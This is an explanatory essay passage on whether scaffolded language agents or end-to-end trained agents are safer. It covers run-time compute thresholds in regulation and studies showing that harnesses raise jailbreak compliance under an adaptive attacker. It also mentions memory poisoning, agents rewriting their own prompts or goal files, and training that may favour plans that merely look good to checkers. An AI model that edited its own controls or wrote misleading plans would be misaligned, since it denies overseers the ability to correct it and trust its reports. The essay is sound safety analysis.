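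Davidson and colleagues note that developers may need smaller buffers if they watch how customers use a model and can cut off risky uses. Developers can do this when the model runs on their own servers, but once they release the weights, anyone can build a scaffold in private.

A trained agent is somewhat easier to test, since more of its ability is in the weights when the evaluator receives it. But outsiders can also put it in a better scaffold, so all three recommendations apply to both designs.

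### Ability that people buy at run time

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has worked out what this means for regulation. The European Union's AI Act uses a training threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to identify the models that need the closest oversight, and a US executive order used 10²⁶. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb, measured in factors of ten:

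effective scale = training computation + 0.7 × extra computation per answer

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is below both thresholds. If someone spends 10,000 (10⁴) times the usual computation on an answer, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations, which is above both.

For a single important question, this takes little compute compared with training. With Ord's round numbers for a model of GPT-4's size, training processes 10¹³ tokens and an ordinary answer takes 1,000. An answer 10,000 times as long takes 10⁷ tokens, a millionth as many as training. But Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau, beyond which more computation doesn't help, and that raising the plateau takes research. The rule is also only an average, and the gains are largest where a program can check the answer.

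Lawmakers could add run-time computation to the threshold, but Ord thinks this would cause serious problems, because the rules would have to identify dangerous uses of a model rather than dangerous models, as they do now. He also considers a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but says this would make the rules more complicated and less clear.

The safety benefits of inference scaling also strengthen the case for scaffolds. If a system gets its ability from 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can run it on only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give researchers time to study them before they spread. Stolen weights would also be worth less, because the thief would have to pay the running costs. An end-to-end trained agent with the same ability and short answers would have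 none of these limits, because the developer would have paid most of the cost before release.

The benefit disappears if the developer uses the expensive loop to train the next model, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Ord points out that a company could then greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing, because the AI Act requires oversight only when the company deploys the model.

### How safety changes inside a scaffold

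Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think advanced models will tend to be safer inside a language agent than operating freely. Experiments show that a scaffold can make a model much safer or much less safe.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models directly and in three scaffolds, scoring 60,112 answers on bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Two of the scaffolds, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several agents, each lowered average safety scores by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model, and has a final call combine the replies. It lowered average safety scores by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 answers.

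The scores dropped partly because the splitting step lost information. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, and this step usually left out the options, so the separate calls answered an open question and the final call turned their replies into a choice. Removing the options alone changes scores by about 5 to 20 points, sometimes upwards, so part of the drop reflects a change in the measurement and not in how the models would treat a user. In a working agent, the same fault could still drop a safety instruction from every call that needed it.

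The averages also combine opposite effects. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software. He acknowledges this as a possible source of bias and calls for an independent team to repeat the study. None of his tests measured whether an agent seeks power or hides its aims.

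Tests with harmful requests have found much larger changes. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measured how often models complied with such requests by themselves and in five scientific agent harnesses. One of the attacks was itself a search loop, in which an automated attacker adapted its requests to the model's replies. Under this attack, GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of requests by itself and 38–60% inside the harnesses. GPT-5.6-Luna's rate rose from 10% to 28–66%. In some other combinations of model and harness, compliance changed little or fell. GPT-5.2 already complied with 56% of requests by itself, so the harnesses had less protection to remove.

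For coding agents, *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that the choice of harness matters more for the safety of stronger models than of weaker ones. With a strong model, the same task might cause harm in one harness and not in another. The benchmark counts a task as compromised if any of four runs causes harm, so a task that causes harm in 20% of runs would be counted as compromised 59% of the time. It also found that models with similar coding ability could differ greatly in safety, and suggests that safety depends strongly on training a model to recognise and respect safety limits while it works. If so, a core model trained on human text with little further training may lack a skill that its scaffold can't supply.

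These results weaken the claim that a scaffold makes a model safe by design, but they aren't evidence that trained agents, which also run in harnesses, are safer. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes safety as a property of a model working in a particular harness and environment. It notes that new risks arise when the loop mixes trusted instructions with outside data and tools, and that a poisoned entry in an agent's memory can steer later actions.

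Developers can also fix some problems by changing the scaffold. Gringras cites an experiment by Rosser and Foerster in which an evolutionary search for safer multi-agent scaffolds improved safety by 79.4%. As with the leap-year tests, editing the scaffold's code is quicker than retraining the model.

*Scaffolded LLMs* points out that a system with a separate goal module is easier to monitor but also easier for a rogue system to modify. An agent could rewrite its own prompts or upgrade the service that stores its memory, while a lone neural network would first have to work out which of its billions of weights to change. Ordinary file permissions can block much of this, because an agent can be given write access to its task list but not to its goal file or tests.

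### Which design will developers choose?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to win because they plan well, take instructions in ordinary language, and give governments and customers explanations they can follow. They concede that such agents may struggle with tasks that need practised skill or experimentation, and that poor performance would draw investment towards reinforcement learning.

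Competition among open-source scaffolds may not favour safe ones. *Scaffolded LLMs* argues that programmers will copy and extend the projects that work best, including those best at following instructions to make as much money as possible. The traits that spread through copying may differ from those programmers think they are selecting. The essay calls its argument speculative.

The evidence so far favours training. OpenAI's o3, using a plain prompt and many samples, beat o1-ioi, which used an elaborate hand-written procedure. This fits computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which use more computation eventually overtake systems built on human insight. Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, disagrees with the usual reading of that lesson, in which only work on the neural network matters. He expects the language models people use in the near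 future to be what we now call scaffolds.

Even if Zhang is right, that may not help the safety argument much, because developers can put a scaffold around a core trained hard for results, and many already do. The hybrid still has an editable goal file, tests and permissions, but developers lose the assurance that the core has no long-range aims of its own. Its written plans are also less trustworthy, because training for results may favour plans that look good to whoever checks them.

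A scaffolded heuristic core is therefore probably the safer of two equally capable systems if its developer doesn't train it on long-range outcomes, keeps its messages readable and prevents it from editing its own controls. The case for this is mostly an argument from design, since the experiments don't test it directly. The two designs, in their pure forms, compare as follows:

| | Text-trained core in a scaffold | Model trained end to end for outcomes |
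|---|---|---|
| Source of failure | Vague goals, drift over long tasks, a flawed verifier, information lost between calls, harmful habits from human text | A flawed reward, goals that matched the intended one only in training, and faults in whatever harness runs the model |
| What people can inspect | The goal, prompts, memory, plans, scores and code, but not the computation inside each call | Its actions and any working it writes out, but not its learned goals |
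| What people can change | The goal, tests, permissions, memory and core model, all without retraining | The prompt and harness at once, but learned goals only through more training |
| Who can add ability | Anyone with access to the core model, through better code or more computation per task | Mainly the developer, through training, though others can still add a scaffold |
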